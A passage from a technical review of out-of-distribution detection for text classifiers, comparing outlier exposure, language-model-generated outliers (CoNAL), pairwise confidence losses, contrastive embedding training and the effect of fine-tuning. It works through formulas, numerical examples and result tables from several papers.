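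| 10 types of web question | Yelp reviews | 10.5 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 13.9 / 20.3 / 29.4 |
| 8 types of web question | the other 2 | 10.1 / 5.2 / 3.0 | 8.4 / 11.6 / 14.9 |

Calibration on ID text clearly improved, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on every dataset. The detection results are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues avoid AUROC because it can be high even when a model is very confident on all outliers. But their own score would be zero for a model that ranks all texts perfectly if its confidence never drops below 50%. Temperature scaling, which changes the ranking only a little, raised the score from 21.7% to 32.6% in the first row. Some of the improvement from their method could likewise come from lower overall confidence rather than better separation of ID and OOD texts.

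Removing one term at a time shows that each works better on a different kind of outlier. With film reviews as outliers, the off-manifold term alone reached 55.4%, and the on-manifold term alone reached at most 43.9%. With withheld newsgroups, the off-manifold term reached 6.2% and the on-manifold term 7.9%. Training the model to be uncertain far from the data seems to help mainly with text from other sources, while smoother behaviour between training texts seems to help with new classes from the same source.

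### A later test on text

More recent work on text still trains with outliers. *DROID* (2025) detects requests that fall outside the set of intents a dialogue system supports, such as a question about the weather put to a banking assistant. It trains on outliers from open-domain text and synthetic outliers, and one experiment varies the number of each kind from 10 to 1,000. On two collections of user requests, CLINC-150 and BANKING-77, F1 on unsupported requests was typically between 95% and 98% even with few outliers. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, F1 rose with the number of outliers. The benefit levelled off at a few hundred of each kind, which agrees with the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that quantity matters less than variety. The experiment does not vary the loss, so it does not show whether a uniform target, an energy margin or an extra class works best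 on a pretrained text model.

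## Generated outliers and losses that compare confidence

Outlier exposure helps most when the training outliers are close to the ID data, but nobody can list in advance the new classes a classifier will encounter. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) say a useful training outlier should be both plausible, meaning it resembles the task's texts in style and format, and semantically novel, meaning it belongs to a class absent from the ID training data.

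Generated outliers should be similar to supported requests but ask for something different. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of someone whose phone has no Bluetooth saying "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The request is OOD, but the classifier may be very confident about it because many supported requests have the form "Turn on ... please". Training on sentences from Wikipedia won't lower the classifier's confidence on such a request, because they are too different from it. An altered copy of a supported request is similar enough, but it may still ask for the same thing as the original, in which case it isn't OOD.

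### Unrelated corpora and edited texts

Unrelated corpora are novel but implausible, and they help only a little when the test outliers are withheld classes. Xu and colleagues raised average AUROC from 71.1% to 74.6% using Wikipedia passages as outliers and the uniform loss of outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues got much larger gains from Wikipedia, but their test outliers came from other sources.

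Research on images found a similar limit. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to separate one class of photographs from random others. On ImageNet, 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier methods, and a single well-chosen one gave an AUROC of 79.3%. But random photographs were not very informative when the anomalies were subtle, such as defects in screws. The differences between a withheld class of questions and the rest are probably closer to these subtle defects than to the differences between ImageNet classes.

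Outliers made by editing tokens stay close to the task's text, but changing even one token can alter the meaning unpredictably, as Xu and colleagues note. Some edits leave the class unchanged, while others produce nonsense. Zheng and colleagues made outliers for one of their comparisons by randomly replacing each token of a training text with probability 0.5.

### Adversarial generation

Zheng and colleagues instead train a network to generate outliers. An encoder turns each request into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into text. A generator learns to produce vectors from random noise, while a discriminator learns to tell them from the vectors of real requests. This alone would only produce imitations of ID text, so they also train the generator to make an auxiliary classifier's output on the decoded text as even as possible. Together, the two objectives should produce text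 that looks like a supported request but has no recognisable intent.

Text generators are hard to train this way because the decoder picks discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass back through that choice. Zheng and colleagues instead give the auxiliary classifier an average of all word embeddings, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. During training, they gradually sharpen these probabilities until nearly all the weight is on one word.

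The final intent classifier is trained to maximise entropy on the generated texts. The table gives its AUROC with the maximum-softmax score in three tests. The first uses requests outside a set of 150 intents. The other two use data from Bixby, Samsung's phone assistant. One tests on withheld intents and the other on chit-chat or nonsense from user logs.

| Training outliers | Outside 150 intents | Bixby, withheld intents | Bixby, chit-chat |
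|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Randomly edited texts | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Unlabelled texts | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |
| Generated texts | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Generated, with unlabelled texts for the generator | 95.8% | 75.9% | 98.6% |

Generated texts gave the best results throughout, but the gain was large only for chit-chat. On withheld intents, the case that motivated the method, the gain was about one percentage point without unlabelled data. This test is very hard because the withheld intents come from the same 67 broad domains that the classifier learns. The quality of the generated texts may also limit the gain. Samples include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get", and a classifier can learn to assign low confidence to broken English without learning anything about new intents.

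The unlabelled texts included both ID and OOD requests. Using them directly as outliers pushed AUROC on withheld intents far below chance, so the classifier was usually more confident on withheld intents than on supported ones. The same texts helped when they were used only to train the generator. Contamination also seems to affect accuracy. On the 150 intents, accuracy was 92.6% without outliers, 91.0% with edited texts, 89.8% with unlabelled texts and 93.3% with generated ones.

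### CoNAL: asking a language model for new classes

Language models can write fluent text about classes that a dataset lacks. CoNAL, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses this ability to generate labels for such classes and then examples of them.

Suppose a news classifier is trained on the labels "world", "sports" and "sci/tech", and "business" is the class withheld for testing. Xu and colleagues prompt OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 with an instruction to list diverse news genres, followed by the three known labels, and GPT-3 continues the list. One continuation tends to stay within a narrow area, so they combine the labels from five. They then delete the withheld label if it appears, because GPT-3's pretraining data may have included the dataset's examples of that class. In real use, correctly guessing a new class would help, so the test probably understates the method's performance.

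Next they use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels, such as "happiness" when "joy" is already a class. This removes about a fifth of the new labels for emotions and for question types, but only 2% for news, where overlapping genres are rarely synonyms.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then generates the examples. Each prompt contains one labeled real text from each known class and ends with a new label drawn at random. The real texts show the style and format to follow, and the new label should make the generated text novel. Repeating this step produces 100,000 texts.

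The results are uneven. With "business" withheld, the label "weather" led to a report about a snowstorm, which is what the method needs. With "sci/tech" withheld, the label "technology" led to a story about Yahoo Japan buying a majority stake in a company. That is business news, a class the classifier already knows. (The label "technology" also shows that deleting the exact name of the withheld class does not delete every near-synonym.)

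### Comparing confidence in pairs

Since some generated texts are really ID, Xu and colleagues wanted a loss that tolerates mistakes in the outlier set. Let $c(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x)$ be the classifier's confidence. Their contrastive confidence loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy whenever an outlier $x'$ receives more confidence than an ID text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{ID},\, x'\sim \text{out}}\big[\max(0,\; c(x') - c(x))\big]$$

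They set $\lambda = 1$. Each training step takes 40 ID texts and 40 outliers and compares all 1,600 pairs.

If two ID texts have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two outliers have 0.7 and 0.4, only one of the four pairs is in the wrong order, because the outlier at 0.7 exceeds the ID text at 0.6 by 0.1. The other three pairs add no penalty, so the mean is $0.1/4 = 0.025$. Training pushes the outlier's 0.7 down and the ID text's 0.6 up with equal force. It does not push on the outlier at 0.4, whereas with four classes the uniform loss would keep pushing that outlier's confidence towards 0.25.

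AUROC is the fraction of the same pairs that are in the right order. Three of the four are, so the maximum-softmax score has an AUROC of 75%. AUROC only counts pairs, while the penalty adds up the sizes of the errors. The count is no use for gradient-based training because a tiny change in confidence usually doesn't change it.

The mean penalty can be much smaller than the share of misordered pairs, though it cannot exceed that share because confidences lie between 0 and 1. If every ID text had a confidence of 0.500 and every outlier 0.501, the mean penalty would be only 0.001, but every pair would be misordered and AUROC would be 0%.

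A correct order also satisfies the loss however narrow the gap is. An ID text at 0.60 and an outlier at 0.59 have no penalty. Adding a margin of 0.2, so that the penalty becomes $\max(0,\; 0.2 + c(x') - c(x))$, would force a gap and raise the penalty in the example to 0.075, but Xu and colleagues do not use one. (The image method *CLIPTTA* (2025), which adapts a model during use, adds a loss with the explicit aim of separating ID and OOD confidence further.)

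The penalty does not ensure calibration either. A classifier with 99% confidence on all ID texts and 98% on all outliers receives no penalty, whether it classifies 99% or 70% of the ID texts correctly. Only the cross-entropy term rewards confidence that matches accuracy.

This leniency is useful when the outlier set includes ID texts by mistake. Even if every supposed outlier is an ordinary ID text, the penalty is zero when all texts have the same confidence, even a high one. The uniform loss, by contrast, lowers the optimal confidence wherever supposed outliers occur.

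### Results with withheld classes

Xu and colleagues tested on four datasets: TREC-10 (types of question), AGNews (news topics), Emotion (feelings in tweets) and TACRED (relations between two entities in a sentence). They withheld one class at a time from the first three datasets and 35 relations from TACRED, keeping only its six largest. All classifiers were BERT-base, and each result is the average of five runs per split.

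Of the earlier methods, kFolden had the highest AUROC. It trains several classifiers, each without one of the known classes, and averages their outputs. In the table, "uniform" is the outlier exposure loss, "pairwise" is the contrastive confidence loss, and the values are AUROC in percent.

| Loss and outliers | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
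| kFolden | 84.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
| Pairwise, Wikipedia | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 | 73.7 |
| Pairwise, generated without new labels | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 77.9 |
| Uniform, generated with new labels | 74.2 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 53.5 | 76.0 |
| Pairwise, generated with new labels (CoNAL) | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| Pairwise, real texts of the withheld classes | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |
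| Uniform, real texts of the withheld classes | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 74.1 for the pairwise loss with Wikipedia, but its four results average 73.7.)

Generated texts helped mostly because they resembled the task data. Prompting GPT-J with real examples but no new labels already reached 77.9%, and adding new labels raised this by 1.5 percentage points. Giving GPT-J the true name of the withheld class would have added only another 1.2 points, for an average of 80.6%. The much larger gap to 88.0% must therefore come from the texts GPT-J generated, not the labels. Manual checks support this. In the news data, 82% of the generated labels were new, but only 41% of the generated texts belonged to a new class.

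Lowering confidence in general does not have the same effect. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier on slightly softened labels and no outliers, reduced average AUROC to 67.4%. On TACRED, every method without real outliers performed close to chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate a pair of entity types, such as a person and a company, with the one known relation in which that pair appeared in training.

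CoNAL also improved selective classification, where the system answers only when it is confident enough and any answer to an OOD text counts as an error. Accuracy averaged over all possible shares of answered texts rose from 89.3% to 92.3%, compared with 90.0% for the best earlier method. CoNAL does not need a large model or a large outlier set. When GPT-J replaced GPT-3 for the labels, average AUROC was 78.7%. Generating 1,000 texts was enough to improve selective classification on every dataset.

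Even with the withheld label deleted, the language models could have copied texts from their pretraining data. But the generated texts shared fewer word sequences with the test sets than real texts of the withheld classes did, which makes large-scale copying unlikely.

### Why the better loss depends on the outliers

The pairwise loss had a higher average than the uniform loss with generated outliers, but the uniform loss averaged almost nine points higher with real ones. The pairwise loss's lead with generated outliers depends entirely on TREC-10. On the other three datasets, the uniform loss averaged 76.7% with generated outliers and the pairwise loss 75.6%.

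On TREC-10, the uniform loss lowered the classifier's accuracy on ID questions from 96.6% to 71.3%, while CoNAL kept it at 96.4%. On the other datasets, the uniform loss lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

Xu and colleagues blame label noise. About half of the generated news texts they checked belonged to known classes. For TREC-10, the errors began in the labels, 52% of which described known classes, because a type such as "entity" covers almost any object or event. The uniform loss then trains the classifier to be uncertain about questions it should classify.

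A small training set makes this worse. TREC-10 has about 2,800 training questions per split, against 100,000 generated ones. In 5,000 steps of 40 texts, a classifier trains on each real question about 71 times and each generated one twice. It could memorise the real questions' labels and still give near-uniform output on other questions of the same kind, including ID test questions. The uniform loss would leave the predicted labels unchanged if data were unlimited, but this may not hold with only 2,800 questions.

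Further experiments support this explanation. When Xu and colleagues mixed ID texts into a set of real outliers, accuracy under the uniform loss fell as the share of ID texts grew, but it stayed stable under the pairwise loss. On TREC-10, the uniform loss began to hurt performance with more than 100 generated texts, whereas performance under the pairwise loss kept improving up to 100,000. On AGNews, the uniform loss lowered accuracy by more than 25 points when the training set was reduced to 300 texts. The pairwise loss lowered it by less than 10 points at the smallest sizes and had no noticeable effect on it from 1,000 texts upwards. With 10,000 or more training texts, the uniform loss detected new classes better despite the noise.

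The pairwise loss's leniency is a disadvantage when the outliers are clean. This loss stops changing the model once each in-distribution training text gets higher confidence than its paired outlier, and a narrow gap in training may disappear on new texts. The uniform loss keeps lowering confidence on every outlier, so it seems the better choice when the outliers are verified or the training set is large. The pairwise loss is safer when the outliers are unverified and the training set is small.

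### Later detectors with model-written outliers

Newer language models write more convincing text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used Llama 3 70B to write the outliers and trained a Llama 2 classifier with an extra class for them. The ID texts were online comments and language model answers, each labelled acceptable or harmful. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better. The "Without outliers" column gives the best result among four scores from a classifier trained only on ID texts.

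| ID and OOD texts | Without outliers | Model-written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments; maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments; film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments; statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Model answers; other harms (sex, drugs, weapons) | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Model answers; other harms (discrimination, hate speech) | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

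These improvements are large, but the prompts described each test category. Llama generated film reviews for the film-review test and maths problems for the maths test, even placing the same unusual marker before each final answer as the real dataset. The experiment shows that model-written texts can largely replace real ones when the developer knows what kind of out-of-distribution text to expect. CoNAL deleted the name of the withheld class, which made its task harder. In a fairer check from the Llama experiments, the detector was trained on generated maths problems and toxic statements and tested on Python exercises. FPR95 was again 0%, although code is easy to tell from comments.

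The detector still wrongly accepted 145 statements about minorities as ID, but 111 of these errors were harmless because the statements received the correct label anyway, toxic or not. The detector's design made little difference. A separate yes-or-no detector had an FPR95 of 8.1% on film reviews, compared with 10.2% for the extra class, and did slightly worse on the statements about minorities.

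Another risk of machine-written outliers is that a text classifier could learn to assign low confidence to text because of its machine-written style. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) finds a similar problem in search engines, where irrelevant passages written by a language model contain artefacts that the search model can learn to rely on instead of relevance. People wrote the OOD texts in most of these tests, so the measured gains cannot come from style alone, but learning this shortcut could still waste part of the training.

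Other recent methods avoid writing new texts. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) pairs a known request with three wrong intents and trains a language model to answer that none of them fits. These examples have almost no label noise if the intents do not overlap, but the requests are all familiar. *DROID* creates synthetic outliers as points in the classifier's feature space. *SCOPE* (2026) monitors the messages in which pilots repeat instructions from air traffic control, and uses other kinds of messages as outliers. It lowers confidence on these outliers instead of adding a class for them, on the grounds that unknown messages are too varied for one class to represent.

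Contamination is also a problem outside text. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) paints unfamiliar objects into photographs and corrects the annotations where this alters a known object. Using a quarter of the synthetic outliers gave most of the improvement in detection and hardly reduced performance on known objects.

### What ID data cannot reveal

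Better generators will not remove the need to guess what future outliers look like. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) continue work they began with others in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, in which a problem is learnable, roughly, if some algorithm with enough data comes close to the best possible result with high probability for every distribution under consideration. They derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and prove that several scenarios are not learnable. They also note that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

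Suppose that one in ten ID texts is a short factual question. In one scenario, outliers never look like such questions, so the best detector accepts all the questions. In another, half of all incoming texts are outliers, and every outlier looks exactly like one of these questions. Accepting the questions would then misclassify 50% of all texts, while rejecting them would misclassify only 5%. The ID training data are identical in both scenarios, so an algorithm trained only on these data has to treat the questions the same way in both. It must therefore perform worse than the best detector in at least one.

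Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are less pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for the learnable cases.

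An outlier set adds information that ID data lack, but only if it resembles the outliers that later appear. In the example, a generated set of short factual questions would lead to the right detector in the second world. In the first world, it could make the detector reject a tenth of normal texts without catching any more outliers.

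## Contrastive training of text representations

Zhou and colleagues train only on ID texts and their labels, without an outlier set. Their contrastive training compares embeddings and aims to place texts of the same class close together and far from texts of other classes. (The contrastive confidence loss in CoNAL compares confidences instead.) The other classes stand in for outliers during training. A model that learns to separate questions about people from questions about numbers may then also separate both from questions about places, which it did not see in training.

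### Two losses on embeddings

Take a batch of $M$ labelled texts. For text $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other texts of its class in the batch, $N(i)$ the texts of other classes, and $A(i)$ both groups together. The supervised contrastive loss, which came to text from image classification, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^{\top} z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i^{\top} z_a/\tau}}$$

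Here $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$ scaled to length one, so $z_i^{\top} z_p$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The fraction is a softmax over the similarities between text $i$ and all the other texts in the batch. The loss is small when text $i$ is much more similar to texts of its own class than to the rest. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax concentrates on the most similar texts, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3.

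They object that this loss has almost no gradient left once same-class similarities are clearly higher than the rest. Their own margin loss uses squared distances between the unscaled embeddings $h_i$, which have $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\!\big(0,\ \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\big)\right]$$

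The first term pulls texts of one class together. The second pushes two texts of different classes apart if their squared distance is below the margin $\xi$. Without outliers it is hard to tune a fixed margin, so Zhou and colleagues recompute it for each batch as the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class:

$$\xi = \max_{i}\ \max_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2$$

They add one of the two losses to the ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight of 2.

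Here is an invented batch with two questions about people and two about numbers, in two dimensions:

| Text | Class | $h$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | people | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A2 | people | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B1 | numbers | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B2 | numbers | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |

The squared distance is 9 between A1 and A2 and 10 between B1 and B2, so $\xi = 10$. Of the four pairs that mix the classes, three have squared distances of 17, 20 and 41, so they incur no penalty. A2 and B1 have a squared distance of 2, which is 8 short of the margin. The first term is 9 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 38. The second term is 8, because A2 and B1 each have an average shortfall of 4. The margin loss is therefore $(38 + 8)/(2 \times 4) = 5.75$.

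A1 has a similarity of 0.8 to A2, 0.6 to B1 and 0 to B2. With $\tau = 0.3$, it contributes $-\ln\frac{14.39}{14.39 + 7.39 + 1} = 0.46$ to the supervised contrastive loss. A2 contributes more, $-\ln\frac{14.39}{14.39 + 24.53 + 7.39} = 1.17$, because it is more similar to B1 (0.96) than to A1 (0.8). By symmetry, B1 contributes 1.17 and B2 contributes 0.46, so the average loss is 0.81.

Only the margin loss depends on the scale of the embeddings. Halving every coordinate cuts it to 1.44 but leaves the supervised contrastive loss at 0.81, because directions do not change. If all four texts had the same embedding, the margin loss would be zero, since the adaptive margin would also be zero. The cross-entropy term prevents this collapse, because a classifier cannot assign different classes to identical embeddings.

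Both losses also need at least two texts of the same class in a batch. With 20 equally common classes and batches of 32, the size Zhou and colleagues use, about a fifth of the texts would be the only one of their class in the batch. A common remedy is to make a second version of each text. Wang and Mine (2024), in *One Stone, Four Birds*, encode every text twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and treat the two slightly different embeddings as members of the same class.

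### Why tight classes should help, and when they cannot

Because the Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the training texts' spread, tighter classes should make unfamiliar texts stand out more. If an unfamiliar text lies 6 units from the nearest class mean, and the training texts have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, its score is $(6/2)^2 = 9$. If contrastive training reduces the standard deviation to 1 without moving the unfamiliar text, the score rises to $(6/1)^2 = 36$.

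However, training may also move the unfamiliar text. If it halves all distances, the text ends up 3 units from the mean, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is 9 again. Contrastive training therefore helps only if it pulls ID texts towards their class means more strongly than it pulls unfamiliar texts.

This can fail when an unseen class lands inside a known cluster. A text half a standard deviation from a class mean scores 0.25, however small the standard deviation is. Training teaches the model to ignore differences within a class, and one of those differences may be what distinguishes the new text. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists real requests that its contrastively trained detector wrongly accepted. The detector classified "What oil is best for chicken" as a question about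 changing a car's oil, and a search for cheap rental skis as a car rental request. Most of the wrongly accepted requests contained a keyword or phrase closely tied to the wrong intent.

### Results across tasks and within one corpus

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT, on four ID datasets: SST-2, IMDB, the TREC-10 questions and 20 Newsgroups. The outliers were test texts from other tasks, including sentence pairs from two logical inference datasets and the English side of two translation datasets. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, averaged over the four ID datasets and five random seeds. The cosine score is based on a text's cosine similarity to the closest held-out ID text.

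| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 94.1 / 35.0 | 90.4 / 46.3 | 93.0 / 33.7 |
| Energy | 94.0 / 34.7 | 90.5 / 43.5 | 93.9 / 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 / 7.3 | 98.3 / 10.5 | 99.5 / 1.7 |
| Cosine | 98.2 / 9.7 | 97.7 / 13.0 | 99.0 / 3.8 |

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. Replacing the maximum-softmax score with the Mahalanobis score reduced FPR95 by almost 28 percentage points without contrastive training, and adding the margin loss reduced it by another 5.6 points. With the maximum-softmax score, the margin loss hardly helped. The supervised contrastive loss made the average worse with every score.

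About four fifths of the average improvement came from SST-2. With Mahalanobis scoring, the margin loss reduced FPR95 from 18.3% to 0.6% on SST-2, but only from 0.7% to 0% on IMDB, from 2.7% to 0.4% on TREC-10 and from 7.3% to 6.0% on 20 Newsgroups.

Several checks support the result within this setting. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The margin loss also helped with three other encoders, and with BERT-base it reduced FPR95 from 21.5% to 8.1%. When Zhou and colleagues used cosine distance in the margin loss, FPR95 was 3.0%, compared with 10.5% for the supervised contrastive loss, which also uses cosine. The difference between the two must therefore come from the form of the loss rather than the distance measure.

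The scoring may miss some outliers when the dataset is small. Zhou and colleagues estimate the class means and the covariance matrix on held-out ID texts. SST-2 has only 872 of these, fewer than the 1,024 dimensions of a RoBERTa-large embedding, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. They use a pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores every direction in which the held-out texts do not vary. The score would therefore miss an outlier that is unusual only in such a direction.

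The results were no longer near-perfect when the outliers came from the same corpus. In this test, Zhou and colleagues withheld one randomly chosen class and averaged the results over five trials. The table again gives AUROC and FPR95.

| Training and score | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, maximum softmax | 73.7 / 56.5 | 76.4 / 80.7 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5 / 56.1 | 77.2 / 74.1 |
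| Margin loss, maximum softmax | 64.1 / 66.4 | 74.6 / 82.0 |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6 / 61.3 | 78.5 / 72.7 |

No combination of loss and score reached an AUROC of 80%. The choice of either made little difference, except that the margin loss made the maximum-softmax score clearly worse on TREC-10. These results show a serious limitation, because the comparison between classes was supposed to prepare the model for new classes within a familiar kind of text.

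### Contrastive training across layers

A transformer computes embeddings for every token at each of its layers, but detectors usually use only the last layer. Cho and colleagues apply the supervised contrastive loss to all layers at once. Their method, LaCL, averages the token embeddings at each of BERT-base's 12 layers, compresses each average to 64 numbers and joins the results into one vector of 768. An extra penalty discourages neighbouring layers from encoding the same information. LaCL also creates an altered copy of each training text by translating it into another language and back, and masks a random stretch of words in each version.

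LaCL gives a new request the label of the most similar training request, and treats low similarity between the two as a sign that the new request is an outlier. It does not use cross-entropy.

Cho and colleagues tested LaCL on requests to dialogue systems. In two tests they withheld half of the intents, and in two others they took the outliers from a different collection. The table shows FPR95 in percent for the cosine score on a single embedding. MirrorBERT is a general method for training a model without labels to give similar embeddings to altered copies of a text. In this comparison it is also trained with the cross-entropy loss.

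| Training | CLINC-150, withheld intents | BANKING-77, withheld intents | CLINC-150; banking requests | CLINC-150; voice assistant requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.0 | 55.6 | 13.1 | 27.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 36.1 | 52.9 | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| MirrorBERT | 34.2 | 48.6 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| LaCL | 26.6 | 35.7 | 4.9 | 8.1 |

(With the Mahalanobis score that they recommend, the method of Zhou and colleagues improves to 8.4% and 13.6% in the last two tests, but not noticeably in the first two.)

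On the voice assistant requests, much of LaCL's advantage may come from using all the layers. Adding up the cosine scores of all layers reduced the cross-entropy model's FPR95 from 27.1% to 11.5%. On the withheld banking intents, it reduced FPR95 only from 55.6% to 52.5%, so most of LaCL's gain there must come from the training itself.

Cho and colleagues confirmed this by adding the components one at a time on the withheld banking intents. FPR95 was 55.4% for the baseline and fell to 39.6% with the supervised contrastive loss, 37.6% after adding the compressed layers and 35.1% after adding the penalty on similar layers. The contrastive loss accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement.

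This seems to contradict the finding that the same loss is useless or harmful, but LaCL's training differs in several ways. It uses altered copies of each text, batches of 128 and a much lower temperature of 0.05, and it drops the cross-entropy term. The experiments do not show which of these changes matters. The altered copies plausibly do, since MirrorBERT also did well with them. Wang and Mine also report that, in their earlier experiments, supervised contrastive training detected outliers better with dropout copies than without copies.

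LaCL also shows that which score works best depends on how the model was trained. On the withheld banking intents, its FPR95 was 35.7% with the cosine score and 47.7% with the Mahalanobis score. Cho and colleagues suggest that embeddings trained without cross-entropy hardly fit the Gaussian distribution that the Mahalanobis score assumes.

### Is fine-tuning needed at all?

All of these methods fine-tune a pretrained model on the ID data before detection. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested detection without this step by applying the Mahalanobis score to embeddings from the pretrained RoBERTa-base.

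Uppaal and colleagues compared this with three kinds of fine-tuning. The first used cross-entropy, the second continued pretraining on the ID texts by predicting masked words and then used cross-entropy, and the third added the supervised contrastive loss to cross-entropy. They also included the method of Zhou and colleagues in some of the tests. The table shows FPR95 in percent with Mahalanobis scoring. The first column averages the results for seven OOD collections with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data. In the last column, the outliers are withheld categories from the same news collection.

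| Training | 20 Newsgroups; seven other collections | IMDB; SST-2 | News; withheld categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 93.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 19.2 | 61.8 | 46.7 |
| Further pretraining, then cross-entropy | 20.0 | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Supervised contrastive | 18.5 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15.5 | not tested | not tested |

When the outliers came from another source, the untouched model was nearly perfect. On six of the seven collections its FPR95 was exactly 0%. When they were new categories from the same source, it was close to useless, with an AUROC of 55%. A score based on the distance to nearby training texts worked better there and reached 81.6%, but the same score reached 92.5% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. (For the withheld categories, the paper prints identical figures for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training in every column.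 This is probably a copying error, so the test cannot compare the two.)

Uppaal and colleagues explain the pattern by how the embeddings are arranged. The pretrained model places each source in its own cluster, with all its classes mixed together. In 20 Newsgroups, the average angle between two class means was 1.5° before fine-tuning. After one pass of fine-tuning it was about 90°, and texts from other sources ended up in the gaps between the class clusters. The ID texts also became less compact in absolute terms, as the average angle between a text and its class mean grew from 4.3° to about 20°.

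Small batches may explain why the contrastive loss failed to tighten the classes in 20 Newsgroups. Uppaal and colleagues trained with batches of four texts. If the 20 classes are equally common, 86% of the texts in such batches have no partner of their own class, so the loss has few same-class pairs to pull together unless the training adds altered copies. After one pass through the training data, the angle between a text and its class mean was 22.0° with the contrastive loss and 19.6° with cross-entropy alone.

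IMDB has only two classes, so most texts have a partner and the loss worked as intended. It moved the class means 136° apart, compared with 87° for cross-entropy, and made the classes slightly tighter. But compact, well-separated classes are evidently not enough to detect a change of source. After ten passes, the contrastive model accepted 80.0% of the SST-2 sentences as ID, compared with 61.8% for cross-entropy.

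Most applications need fine-tuning because a pretrained model cannot classify texts into the task's labels. Training only a classification layer on top of the frozen model reached at most 61% accuracy, even after 100 passes, while full fine-tuning reached 86% in ten. Uppaal and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model but stopping early. With inference pairs from the RTE dataset as outliers for 20 Newsgroups, the AUROC of the model with further pretraining fell from 95.5% after one pass of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten.

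### Adding information or recovering it

If fine-tuning removes information that detection needs, the margin loss might only be undoing some of the damage. The best evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They retested both losses with RoBERTa-base and tested the two kinds of shift separately. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and paired two collections of toxic comments with each other. For semantic shift, they withheld classes from four datasets of news and user requests. In a third test, the outliers came from other tasks. All figures are average FPR95 in percent with Mahalanobis scoring.

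| Model | Background shift | Withheld classes | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9 | 70.7 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 81.0 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 82.6 | 38.2 | 35.3 |
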